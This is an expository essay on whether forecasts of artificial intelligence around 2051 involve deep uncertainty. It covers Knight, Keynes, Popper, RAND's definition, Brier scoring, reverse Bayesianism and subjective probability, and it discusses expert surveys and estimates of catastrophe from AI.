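# Deep uncertainty in long-range technology forecasting: the case of artificial intelligence 25 years ahead

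## What deep uncertainty means

Deep uncertainty is a term from policy analysis, the study of how governments and other organisations choose between courses of action. *Managing deep uncertainty* (Kwakkel) uses it for decisions in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, and how much each outcome matters. Climate change is the usual example. *Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2024), a set of university lecture notes, gives the long-term impact of artificial intelligence (AI) as another, because it depends on technological, social and political factors that nobody can predict well.

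Researchers dispute whether the term "deep uncertainty" fits forecasts of AI about 25 years ahead, to 2051 or so. The answer matters because a planner who trusts a probability can weigh the costs of a policy against it, while one who trusts no probability needs another way to choose.

### Risk and uncertainty

Four forecasts show how much the knowledge behind a prediction can vary.

| Forecast | Possible outcomes | Probabilities | Mechanism |
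|---|---|---|---|
| The throw of a fair die | Six faces | One in six each, from the symmetry of the die | Simple physics, too sensitive for anyone to predict a single throw |
| Whether a 40-year-old insurance customer dies within a year | Death or survival | A rate from the records of many similar people | General causes of death well understood, this customer's future health unknown |
| A national election next year | A short list of parties or candidates, with some chance of a late entrant | Estimates from polls and a limited number of past elections | Clear voting rules, partly understood voters |
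| AI in 2051 | No agreed list | Estimates that differ widely between experts | Competing accounts of what drives progress |

Most later writers start from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he sorted probability judgments by how people arrive at them. *A priori* probabilities can be calculated from general principles. A player can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die, and Knight thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. Statistical probabilities, such as the death rates in a life-insurance table, come from counting cases. An insurer has to count fires because general principles are useless for calculating the chance that a building will burn down. Knight called the remaining judgments estimates. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who can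 work through costs and demand but has no adequate set of similar decisions to show how often such judgments are wrong.

Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know, from calculation or past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases. He kept "uncertainty" for what they cannot measure, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. The difference affects what businesses can pass on to customers. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they can treat the breakages as a fixed cost and include it in their prices. The manufacturer with the new factory cannot do that with the chance of having misjudged the market.

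Knight thought the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was a matter of degree. Cases range from a uniform group of insured lives to a wholly unique judgment, and he doubted that any real case sits exactly at either end. He also insisted that the manufacturer does form a probability and acts on it. He even held that, for a single decision taken on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He objected to treating the manufacturer's probability as objective, like the rate in an insurance table. So anyone who cites Knight to show that nobody can have a probability for AI in 2051 is claiming more than he did.

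### The three parts of deep uncertainty

Knight's distinction concerns probabilities alone. The standard definition of deep uncertainty is wider. It comes from a study at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, listed three things that analysts may not know or that the parties to a decision may not agree on:

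1. the conceptual models that describe how the main forces shaping the long-term future relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The definition joins its three parts with "and/or", so trouble with any one of them is enough to make uncertainty deep. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current summary of the field, uses the same three parts almost word for word.

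Forecasters disagree about how to model AI progress. Some project it from trends in processing power and hardware spending, while others ask researchers for their judgment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and then checked and revised by human researchers, compares the results. Models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The most recent large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047 for a related but more demanding target, which explains part of the gap. Different targets do not explain all the disagreement in the field, since Sarma and colleagues also find people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data,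 who reach very different conclusions.

Under the RAND definition, a decision could count as deeply uncertain because people disagree over values, even if they share a forecast. Two officials could agree that AI has a 60% chance of doing most office work by 2051 and still disagree about whether cheaper services would make up for the lost jobs. The dispute over long-range forecasts of AI is about the other two parts of the definition, models and probabilities.

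Lempert and colleagues expected deep uncertainty over long periods because people who live in the future will make decisions that shape it, and because the forces that matter most by then may be hard to imagine from present experience. AI in 2051, for example, will depend partly on what governments and companies choose to do in the 2030s and 2040s. Lempert and colleagues responded with robust decision making, a method for finding policies that do reasonably well across many futures.

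### Levels of uncertainty

*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia article by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, divides the conditions between knowing everything and knowing nothing into five levels.

Level 1 is a clear enough future. The analyst admits some doubt but does not measure it, as with next week's refuse collection. At most, the analyst checks whether small changes to a model's inputs alter the result. At level 2, analysts assign probabilities to alternative futures, and statistics describe the doubt adequately. Examples are the insurance table and a trend forecast with a confidence interval. At level 3, analysts rank the alternative futures by likelihood but do not assign them probabilities. Walker and colleagues give the example of three forecasts of demand for air travel, each based on a different assumption about economic growth.

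At level 4, analysts can list many plausible futures but cannot rank them, or decision-makers cannot agree on a ranking. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that serve Boston, which charts warming of up to seven degrees and changes in rainfall from a 10% fall to a 30% rise. Planners can work out which combinations of warming and rainfall would leave the city short of water. If they cannot say which combinations are more likely, their problem is at level 4. At level 5, the future is unknown, and people know only that they do not know. Walker and colleagues cite the deep recession of 2009, which grew out of trouble in the American mortgage market, and the Japanese earthquake of 2011, which led to a tsunami, a nuclear disaster and worldwide shortages of car parts.

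Deep uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5. The boundary is not sharp, because the level depends on the observer. Walker and colleagues note that some people had forecast the mortgage crisis, so the crisis was not an unknown future for those people.

The boundary with level 2 is harder to draw because the scale does not specify whether subjective probabilities, which express a person's degree of belief, count as statistical uncertainty. Walker and colleagues report that the policy analyst Edward Quade counted them as such, along with probabilities based on frequencies. On his classification, an expert who sincerely gives AGI a 60% chance by 2051 moves the question to level 2 just by stating that number. Anyone who accepts only probabilities backed by records would leave it at level 4 or 5.

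### Four meanings of "probabilities cannot be assigned"

People who call a forecast deeply uncertain often add that probabilities cannot be assigned to it. That claim can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Knight's point about unique situations applies here, because no frequencies exist. The year 2051 will happen once, and there are no earlier civilisations that developed AI whose outcomes we could count. Next year's election will also happen only once, yet election forecasters publish probabilities for it. The absence of frequencies rules out a statistical probability in Knight's sense, but his successors disagree about whether it rules out every other kind.

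**Experts do not agree.** Walker and colleagues hold that a situation cannot be treated probabilistically if experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Yet if ten experts give answers ranging from 10% to 90%, each of them still has a probability. The lack of a shared probability is a serious obstacle for a government that needs a figure all parties will accept. It is less obviously a problem for one of the experts making up her own mind, since she may treat the other nine answers as evidence.

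**The evidence does not single out one number.** This difficulty arises even for a person thinking alone. Knight imagined someone who may look into an urn of red and black balls but may not count them. After looking, she might confidently reject both 5% and 95% as the share of red balls but have no grounds for preferring 55% to 60%. Doss-Gollin summarises a comparable case from climate forecasting, in which the climate scientist Stephen Schneider calculated that the chance of dangerous warming by 2100 (above 3.5°C, for instance) ran from under 25% to nearly 40%, depending on his assumptions about emissions and how strongly the climate responds to them. Some decision theorists represent a person's beliefs in such cases as a set of probability functions instead of a single one, as Helgeson notes.

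**The list of outcomes is incomplete.** Standard decision theory starts from a table whose rows are the available actions and whose columns are the possible states of the world. As Helgeson explains, the columns have to cover every contingency that matters before the theory can be applied. A roulette player can do this by listing the slots on the wheel, but a person thinking about AI in 2051 may have failed to think of some important development at all, a condition called unawareness. Knight mentioned something similar in passing when he allowed for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Adding a column headed "anything else" makes the list formally complete, but it is then hard to decide how much probability to put there and to say what any action would lead to if that column came true.

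Each of these difficulties needs a different response. A good collection of historical cases would help with missing frequencies but do little about developments without precedent. Experts could talk until they agreed, but they might settle on a number that the evidence does not support.

### What a forecast for 2051 has to specify

A forecast about AI in 2051 must concern a definite event before anyone can give it a probability. Sarma and colleagues separate three kinds of target that people often confuse: capability, meaning what a system can do; deployment, meaning how far businesses and public bodies use such systems; and the transformation of society that might follow. A system could match a human lawyer in a laboratory years before courts allow it to appear, and courts could allow it without much change in how most people live.

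The large 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned above shows how much the choice matters. Respondents gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. The two medians are 69 years apart and fall on either side of 2051, so whether the researchers expect the milestone by then depends on which one is meant. Even when the definition stays the same, framing it differently can move the estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

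A forecast also needs criteria, fixed in advance, for judging whether it came true. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, attaches detailed criteria to its questions, and some of its AGI questions include a test of robotics. Such criteria are difficult to write for 2051. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems, often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A forecast tied to a test from 2026 could come true early and be uninformative, while one tied to a phrase such as "human-level" might leave the judges of 2051 arguing over whether it had come true.

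A usable question about capability might be whether, by the end of 2051, a company will sell a system that can complete 90% of a fixed list of office tasks without human help. The work would have to meet the standard of a typical professional, as judged by a panel appointed under published rules. A question about deployment would be what share of those tasks machines perform in actual offices. Forecasters could easily have reason to assign different probabilities to the two.

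### How forecasters are scored

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. A single credence is hard to check. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have been wrong, or she may have been right, since a 70% chance leaves a 30% chance that the event won't happen.

Over many forecasts it becomes possible to check for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Suppose that a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them occur. On those ten she is perfectly calibrated. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared distance between the forecast $p$ and the result $o$, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

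$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. For the forecaster who said 70% every time, the seven events that occurred contribute 0.09 each and the three that did not contribute 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who said 90% every time would score 0.25, the same as one who knew nothing and said 50% every time. A forecaster who could tell the events apart, and gave 90% to the seven that occurred and 10% to the three that did not, would score 0.01. Accuracy therefore depends on more than calibration, since the forecaster who said 70% every time was calibrated but could not tell which events would occur.

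Applying these tools to a single forecast about 2051 reveals almost nothing. A credence of 70% in HLMI by that year will eventually score 0.09 if HLMI arrives by then and 0.49 if it doesn't, but neither score will show whether 70% was sensible in 2026. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Knight described one way around the problem, which is to group judgments by who made them and check how often that person has been right about other things. This works for AI in 2051 only if skill at forecasting over shorter periods carries over to 25-year forecasts.

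Another way to get a starting figure is to use a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in a reference class of similar past cases. The choice of class can mislead badly. Knight repeated a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. The population at home included infants and the very old, so the lower rate did not necessarily mean that the Philippines were healthier. Knight also remarked that one can always form a class by accepting a loose enough idea of similarity. For AI in 2051, the candidates include earlier predictions about AI, earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity, and earlier research programmes with very large budgets. There is no reason to expect the same base rate from all of them.

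### Three views of AI in 2051

There are three competing positions on how a forecaster should handle a well-specified question about AI in 2051. The first, which draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Karl Popper, is that nobody can give a meaningful probability. The second is that a person can always give a probability, however little evidence there is. The third is that the evidence justifies a range of probabilities but no single number within it.

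## The case that no probability can be given

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this view its best-known statement in his 1937 article *The General Theory of Employment*. He ranked forecasts by their uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, because a player can work out the odds. Life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. For these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

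AI in 2051 would fit easily on that list. It depends on inventions, and it is 25 years away, a horizon between those of Keynes's copper price and his 1970 example.

The copper price is the weakest of Keynes's examples. An economist could use old records to count how often copper doubled in price over twenty years. But that frequency is a good guide only if whatever moved the price in the past keeps working in the same way, and Keynes thought people assume this far too readily. He believed this assumption was one of three conventions people fall back on when they must act without knowledge. The second is to assume that current prices already reflect a correct view of the future, and the third is to copy the majority because they distrust their own judgement. The median of an expert survey could be a convention of this kind if respondents with no view of their own repeat a date they have heard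 from colleagues. Keynes warned that opinions with such a flimsy basis can change suddenly and violently.

Keynes had worked out the theory behind this earlier, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion and denied that every such relation has a numerical value. If the barometer was high but the clouds were black, he thought, rain might be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and the decision to take an umbrella could be arbitrary. His theory still allows some comparisons without numbers. A person could be sure that HLMI by 2051 is at least as likely as HLMI by 2040 without having a figure for either date, because anything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2051.

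John Kay and Mervyn King revived the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They separate uncertainty that people can resolve, by looking up the answer or using a known probability distribution, from radical uncertainty, which people cannot resolve in either way. Their examples include the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011. Barack Obama's advisers gave him widely differing probabilities that bin Laden was inside, and he concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty, a figure that can come from strong evidence on both sides or from almost no evidence. Kay and King take his conclusion to mean that he did not know, and they think the percentages hid that fact.

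The economist G. L. S. Shackle, inspired by Keynes's work, developed potential surprise theory as a replacement for probability (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, *Introduction*, 2022). It scores each outcome by how surprised a person would be if it occurred. An outcome that nothing seems to prevent gets zero, and one that seems impossible gets the maximum. Suppose a forecaster sees no obstacle to any of three futures for 2051, in which machines do most office work, about half of it, or little more than they do now. All three get zero. If she then thinks of a fourth future and sees no obstacle to it, it also gets zero and the other scores stay the same. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so she could give the fourth future some probability only by taking it from the others.

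Andreoletti and colleagues report that in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered this the only fully formalised alternative to probability for making decisions, but that it has since been largely forgotten. That may be partly because it leaves a good deal unsettled. For example, a planner who gives zero surprise to all three futures still doesn't know how much to spend on preparing for each.

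### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Keynes thought the evidence was too poor for a calculation. The philosopher Karl Popper claimed that there was a logical barrier. His target was historicism, his name for the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course, and Marxism was his main example. He set out the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, reproduces its five steps, which run roughly as follows:

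1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, which Popper defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He also claimed a formal proof, published much later, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

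Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not know now but will know later, nobody has it now. A professor could similarly tell a class that they will fail to answer some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is correct, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape the next century, as they shaped the last one, but this is a generalisation from experience rather than the proof Popper had promised.

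Even if step 2 is sound, it only rules out predicting what a discovery will be, not when it will come. An oncologist can have a view on whether some treatment will double survival from pancreatic cancer by 2045 without knowing which molecule will do it. The effects of a discovery may also be predictable, particularly when the discovery is defined by them. Mises Wire notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set. HLMI is a target of this sort, because its definition covers what the machines do and at what cost, but not how they work.

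Popper's argument does make dates harder to predict. If HLMI needs only more computing power, a forecaster can try to project the supply. But if it needs new ideas, she may not know how many, and she would also have to know how hard they are to find, which people usually learn by finding them.

In a passage that naimisha_forest quotes, Popper also allowed that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. This exemption is little help with AI in 2051, which depends heavily on future research. But Popper was attacking claims to know the future scientifically, and someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2051 is not claiming to know whether it will arrive. His argument therefore leaves open whether someone can reasonably hold a degree of belief about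 it.

### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower and more practical argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on the published probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, though they do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. A state that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to supply one.

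One way to estimate a probability is by induction from a reference class of similar past events. For a car insurer, choosing a different set of past accidents might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these, they argue, is evidence of whether someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

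A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model, as scientists do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable physical system to model for AI. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and irrelevant to loss of control.

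A reader commenting beneath their essay pointed out another difference from asteroids. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and a government can then decide whether deflection is worth paying for. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. If a probability of catastrophe already includes people's precautions, a government cannot use it to decide whether to take them.

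That leaves subjective judgement, for which Narayanan and Kapoor turn to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in late 2022, and they regard it as the best exercise of its kind. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart. Few participants changed their minds. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation about how an AI takeover might happen, with little quantitative modelling.

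A government might still trust whichever forecasters have the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters. F always reports the true probability of an event. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Write $\varepsilon$ for G's floor of 0.01. Her average penalty on the Brier score, the squared-error measure of accuracy, is then

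$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon - p)^2 \, dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Chance variation in the scores is far larger. An evaluator would need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ forecasts, or a trillion, to be confident that F was better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the number falls to about a hundred million. So a forecaster could give 1% to dangers whose real chance is one in a million, and no feasible record of her forecasts would be long enough to show the error.

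The logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters an incentive to choose the upper end of their range, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect selection bias as well, since people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

### How much of this applies to AI capability

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful". Milestones arrive often enough for forecasters to build a track record. A government preparing for economic disruption also does not need a justification that would satisfy everyone.

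The thought experiment about F and G barely applies here, because the disputed probabilities are not tiny. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI, so by their estimate it is somewhat more likely than not to arrive by 2051. Errors in mid-range probabilities can be detected with far fewer forecasts. If a forecaster's probabilities are always off by ten percentage points, their average Brier score is 0.01 worse than it would be with correct probabilities, and by the same rough calculation about a thousand forecasts would reveal the error.

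The criticism of brain-comparison models applies fully to forecasts of capability, since those models forecast capability. Selection could push dates for HLMI earlier just as it could push estimates of catastrophe higher. The long wait before anyone can score a forecast is as much a problem for capability as for catastrophe.

Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It did as well as ordinary scoring when forecasters estimated the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the 2022 tournament also used it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that when there is little new evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last published median. The range of forecasts could then narrow without anyone having learned anything. Keynes described much the same process among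 investors who copy one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about milestones is that forecasters choose ones that are easy to judge and then read too much into them. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that definition too weak to matter for policy, since exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers. This objection applies to particular questions and a better question could meet it, so it gives no reason to think that a well-specified question about 2051 has no probability.

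### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Any list of outcomes for AI in 2051 is probably incomplete. According to Andreoletti and colleagues, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that nobody can foresee even the questions that future scientists will ask. Decision theorists call this condition unawareness and have a small literature on it. Helgeson cites attempts by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø to build it into standard decision theory.

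Karni and Vierø's best-known proposal is a rule for what to do when a new outcome comes to light. Suppose a forecaster lists three futures for 2051, and then someone mentions one she had never considered, an international treaty that shuts down advanced AI. She gives it 20%.

| Outcome in 2051 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do most office work | 50% | 40% |
| People do most office work, with help from machines | 30% | 24% |
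| AI stalls near its 2026 level for technical reasons | 20% | 16% |
| A treaty shuts down advanced AI | Not listed | 20% |

She has multiplied each old probability by 0.8, so the first three outcomes keep their ratio of 5 to 3 to 2. For any old outcome $A$ and new outcome $N$, the rule is

$$P_{\text{after}}(A) = P_{\text{before}}(A) \times \bigl(1 - P_{\text{after}}(N)\bigr)$$

When a forecaster learns of a new possible outcome, she scales down the probabilities of the others to make room for it. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence eliminates some outcomes and the forecaster scales up the probabilities of those that remain.

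The rule does not supply the 20%, and it does not always give the right answer for the old outcomes. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that learning of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Perhaps the forecaster thought a future in which machines do most office work was more likely than a stall because AI systems had improved quickly on a set of tests. A colleague then raises a possibility she had not considered, that the developers might have trained their systems on the test questions. She now has less reason to think that future more likely than a stall, so the ratio between the two probabilities should change.

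A forecaster who lists possible outcomes in a table but hasn't thought of a treaty can cover it only with a catch-all row for anything else. She could base that row's probability on how often earlier forecasters missed something important, but this assumes she is about as likely to miss something as they were. Calculation won't settle the probability because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

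The value of the catch-all is even less clear. Helgeson describes a milder version of the problem in the study of Boston's reservoirs, where planners divide future climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". The dry category covers many climates, so no single figure for the reliability of the water supply fits them all, but the planners know that reliability is below 95% in every one. A catch-all for AI could contain both a cure for ageing and a war, with no such limit on how good or bad the outcome could be.

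Even a small catch-all can then decide the result. Suppose the listed outcomes have a combined probability of 90%, the catch-all has the remaining 10%, and a policy is worth 5 units on average across the listed outcomes. If the policy's value in the catch-all could be anything from −100 to +100, its overall expected value could be anything from −5.5 to +14.5. The forecaster therefore cannot tell whether the policy is worth having, however carefully she has analysed the listed outcomes.

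This is a serious problem for someone choosing a policy, but a smaller one for someone answering a yes-or-no question. Either HLMI exists by the end of 2051 or it doesn't, and every unforeseen development falls under one answer or the other. The forecaster still has to allow for developments she has not imagined that could lead to HLMI or hinder it, but she does not have to describe them or judge how good or bad they would be.

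### Acting without a number

Anyone who refuses to give a probability still has to make decisions. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on a retraining scheme that would save £10 billion if HLMI arrives by 2051 and nothing if it does not. If the government declines, and only money matters, it has acted as though the chance were below 10%. The objection is that the government therefore has a probability whether or not a minister states one, and that stating it would at least let other people argue with it. Philosophers have developed this objection into formal arguments about betting, which form part of the case that a probability can always be given.

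Keynes agreed that people behave exactly as if they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its probability, and wrote that the need to act compels them to. He thought they do this by overlooking the awkward fact that they do not know, so their behaviour is not evidence of knowledge.

A defender of his view can add that the government's choice reveals very little. It implies only an upper limit of 10%, and even that holds only if money was all that mattered. The minister may have doubted that the scheme would work. Another department may be spending heavily on the assumption that HLMI is coming, in which case the government is not acting on a single probability. The critic will answer that stated probabilities would expose this sort of inconsistency. That is a fair reason to write numbers down, but it does not show that the evidence supports any particular number.

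Decision-makers can also sometimes choose without a probability. Helgeson mentions two rules for doing so. Dominance favours an option that does at least as well as its rivals in every state and better in some, but often no option meets that test. The other rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which can be extremely cautious. In a similar spirit, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates of AI risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

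Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asked why the policies should not also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a judgement of probability, though in words, on a subject where they consider forecasts unreliable. They could reply that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They say this in a footnote, and for that reason leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger.

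This principle is about what governments owe their citizens, and it gives a government a default when the evidence is poor. A student choosing a career, or a company deciding whether to build a data centre, has no such default and has to weigh the possibilities somehow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers.

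## The case that a probability can always be given

A student choosing a career and a company considering a data centre will both act on some view of the future. The subjective theory of probability starts from choices like these. It treats a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, so a person can have a probability even for an event with no past frequency.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out the theory in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, partly as a reply to Keynes. He said he could not perceive the logical relations between evidence and conclusion that Keynes had described, and he proposed to measure beliefs by what people do. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the right road but isn't sure, and she sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. Suppose the wrong road would cost her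 60 minutes, and she would go up to 15 minutes out of her way to ask but no further. If $p$ is her degree of belief that she has the right road, carrying on without asking costs her $(1-p) \times 60$ minutes on average. At the longest detour she would accept, the two costs are equal:

$$(1-p) \times 60 = 15, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.75$$

She needs no records of earlier travellers to arrive at this.

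The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory a few years later. He summed it up as "probability does not exist", meaning that probabilities describe people's opinions rather than the world. For de Finetti, even a probability based on the death rates in an insurance table is an opinion, though almost everybody with the same records will share it. On this view, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is a matter of how much people agree.

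The American statistician Leonard Savage generalized the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed rules for consistent choice. One is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. He then proved that anyone who follows all the rules acts as if she had assigned each event a single probability.

We can find a forecaster's probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2051 by offering her a choice between two bets. One pays £100 if AGI exists by then, and the other pays £100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is red. She might prefer the AGI bet if 5 of the balls are red, and the urn bet if 95 are. If she has no preference when 40 are red, her probability is 0.40. Both bets pay the same prize, so the result does not depend on how much she values money.

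The weak point of the procedure is that Savage's rules require her to be able to compare any two options. She may have no settled preference anywhere between 25 and 60 red balls. If pressed, she will give an answer, but she might give a different one tomorrow. Savage's theorem cannot show that she is making a mistake, because it assumes that people always have settled preferences. Daniel Ellsberg later described choices that many careful people make and that break another of the rules. Defenders of the theory reply that she will have to choose eventually, and that a number she can defend is a better basis for choosing than her mood on the day.

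### What the betting argument proves

Ramsey and de Finetti both argued that a person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability if she is to avoid a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if AGI arrives by 2051, and 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet will win, so she pays 1.20 to receive 1 and loses 0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If she valued both bets at 0.30 and sold them at that price, she would collect 0.60 and have to pay out 1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her two prices add up to 1.

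The same reasoning applies to more complicated beliefs. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of first arriving before 2040, a 30% chance of first arriving from 2040 to 2051, and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2051. A bookmaker could sell her bets on the two shorter periods for 0.60 in total and buy a bet on the whole period from her for 0.50. Her winnings on the bets she bought will always equal what she owes on the bet she sold, so she is certain to lose 0.10.

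The argument therefore shows that probabilities should be coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at those odds would guarantee the forecaster a loss. It does not show that they are accurate. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2051 a 99% chance and its absence a 1% chance is coherent, and so is one who reverses the figures. Checking for coherence can still expose mistakes, because people often give dates and probabilities for related milestones without making sure they are consistent.

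The argument also does not show that everyone must have a single probability. De Finetti assumed that a person will buy or sell a bet at the same price, but most traders do not. A bookmaker could not guarantee a profit from someone who would buy the bet on AGI at 0.40 or less, sell it at 0.70 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

Real bets are a poor way to measure beliefs about 2051. At 3% interest, a payment of 1 made 25 years from now is worth about 0.48 today, so someone who pays 0.30 for the bet on AGI may think it has a 63% chance of paying out. She might also expect money to be worth much less to her in a world with AGI, which would lower the price she would pay without changing her belief. Savage's urn avoids both problems if both prizes would be paid in the same year and circumstances, but that would be hard to arrange in practice.

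### Words and numbers

People who will not give a number usually give a word, which may mean different things to different readers. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30% but told him in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean better odds than that, and the invasion failed.

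Experiments have found the same problem in ordinary language. When researchers asked people what probability they understood by "possible", the middle half of the answers covered as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning also depends on the subject. Mellers and colleagues report that most people take "a good chance" of being assaulted to mean a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. If two AI researchers agree that AGI by 2051 is "a real possibility", one may mean 15% and the other 60%, and neither will discover that they disagree. Nobody could score their forecasts in 2051 either, because "a real possibility" is consistent with AGI having arrived or not.

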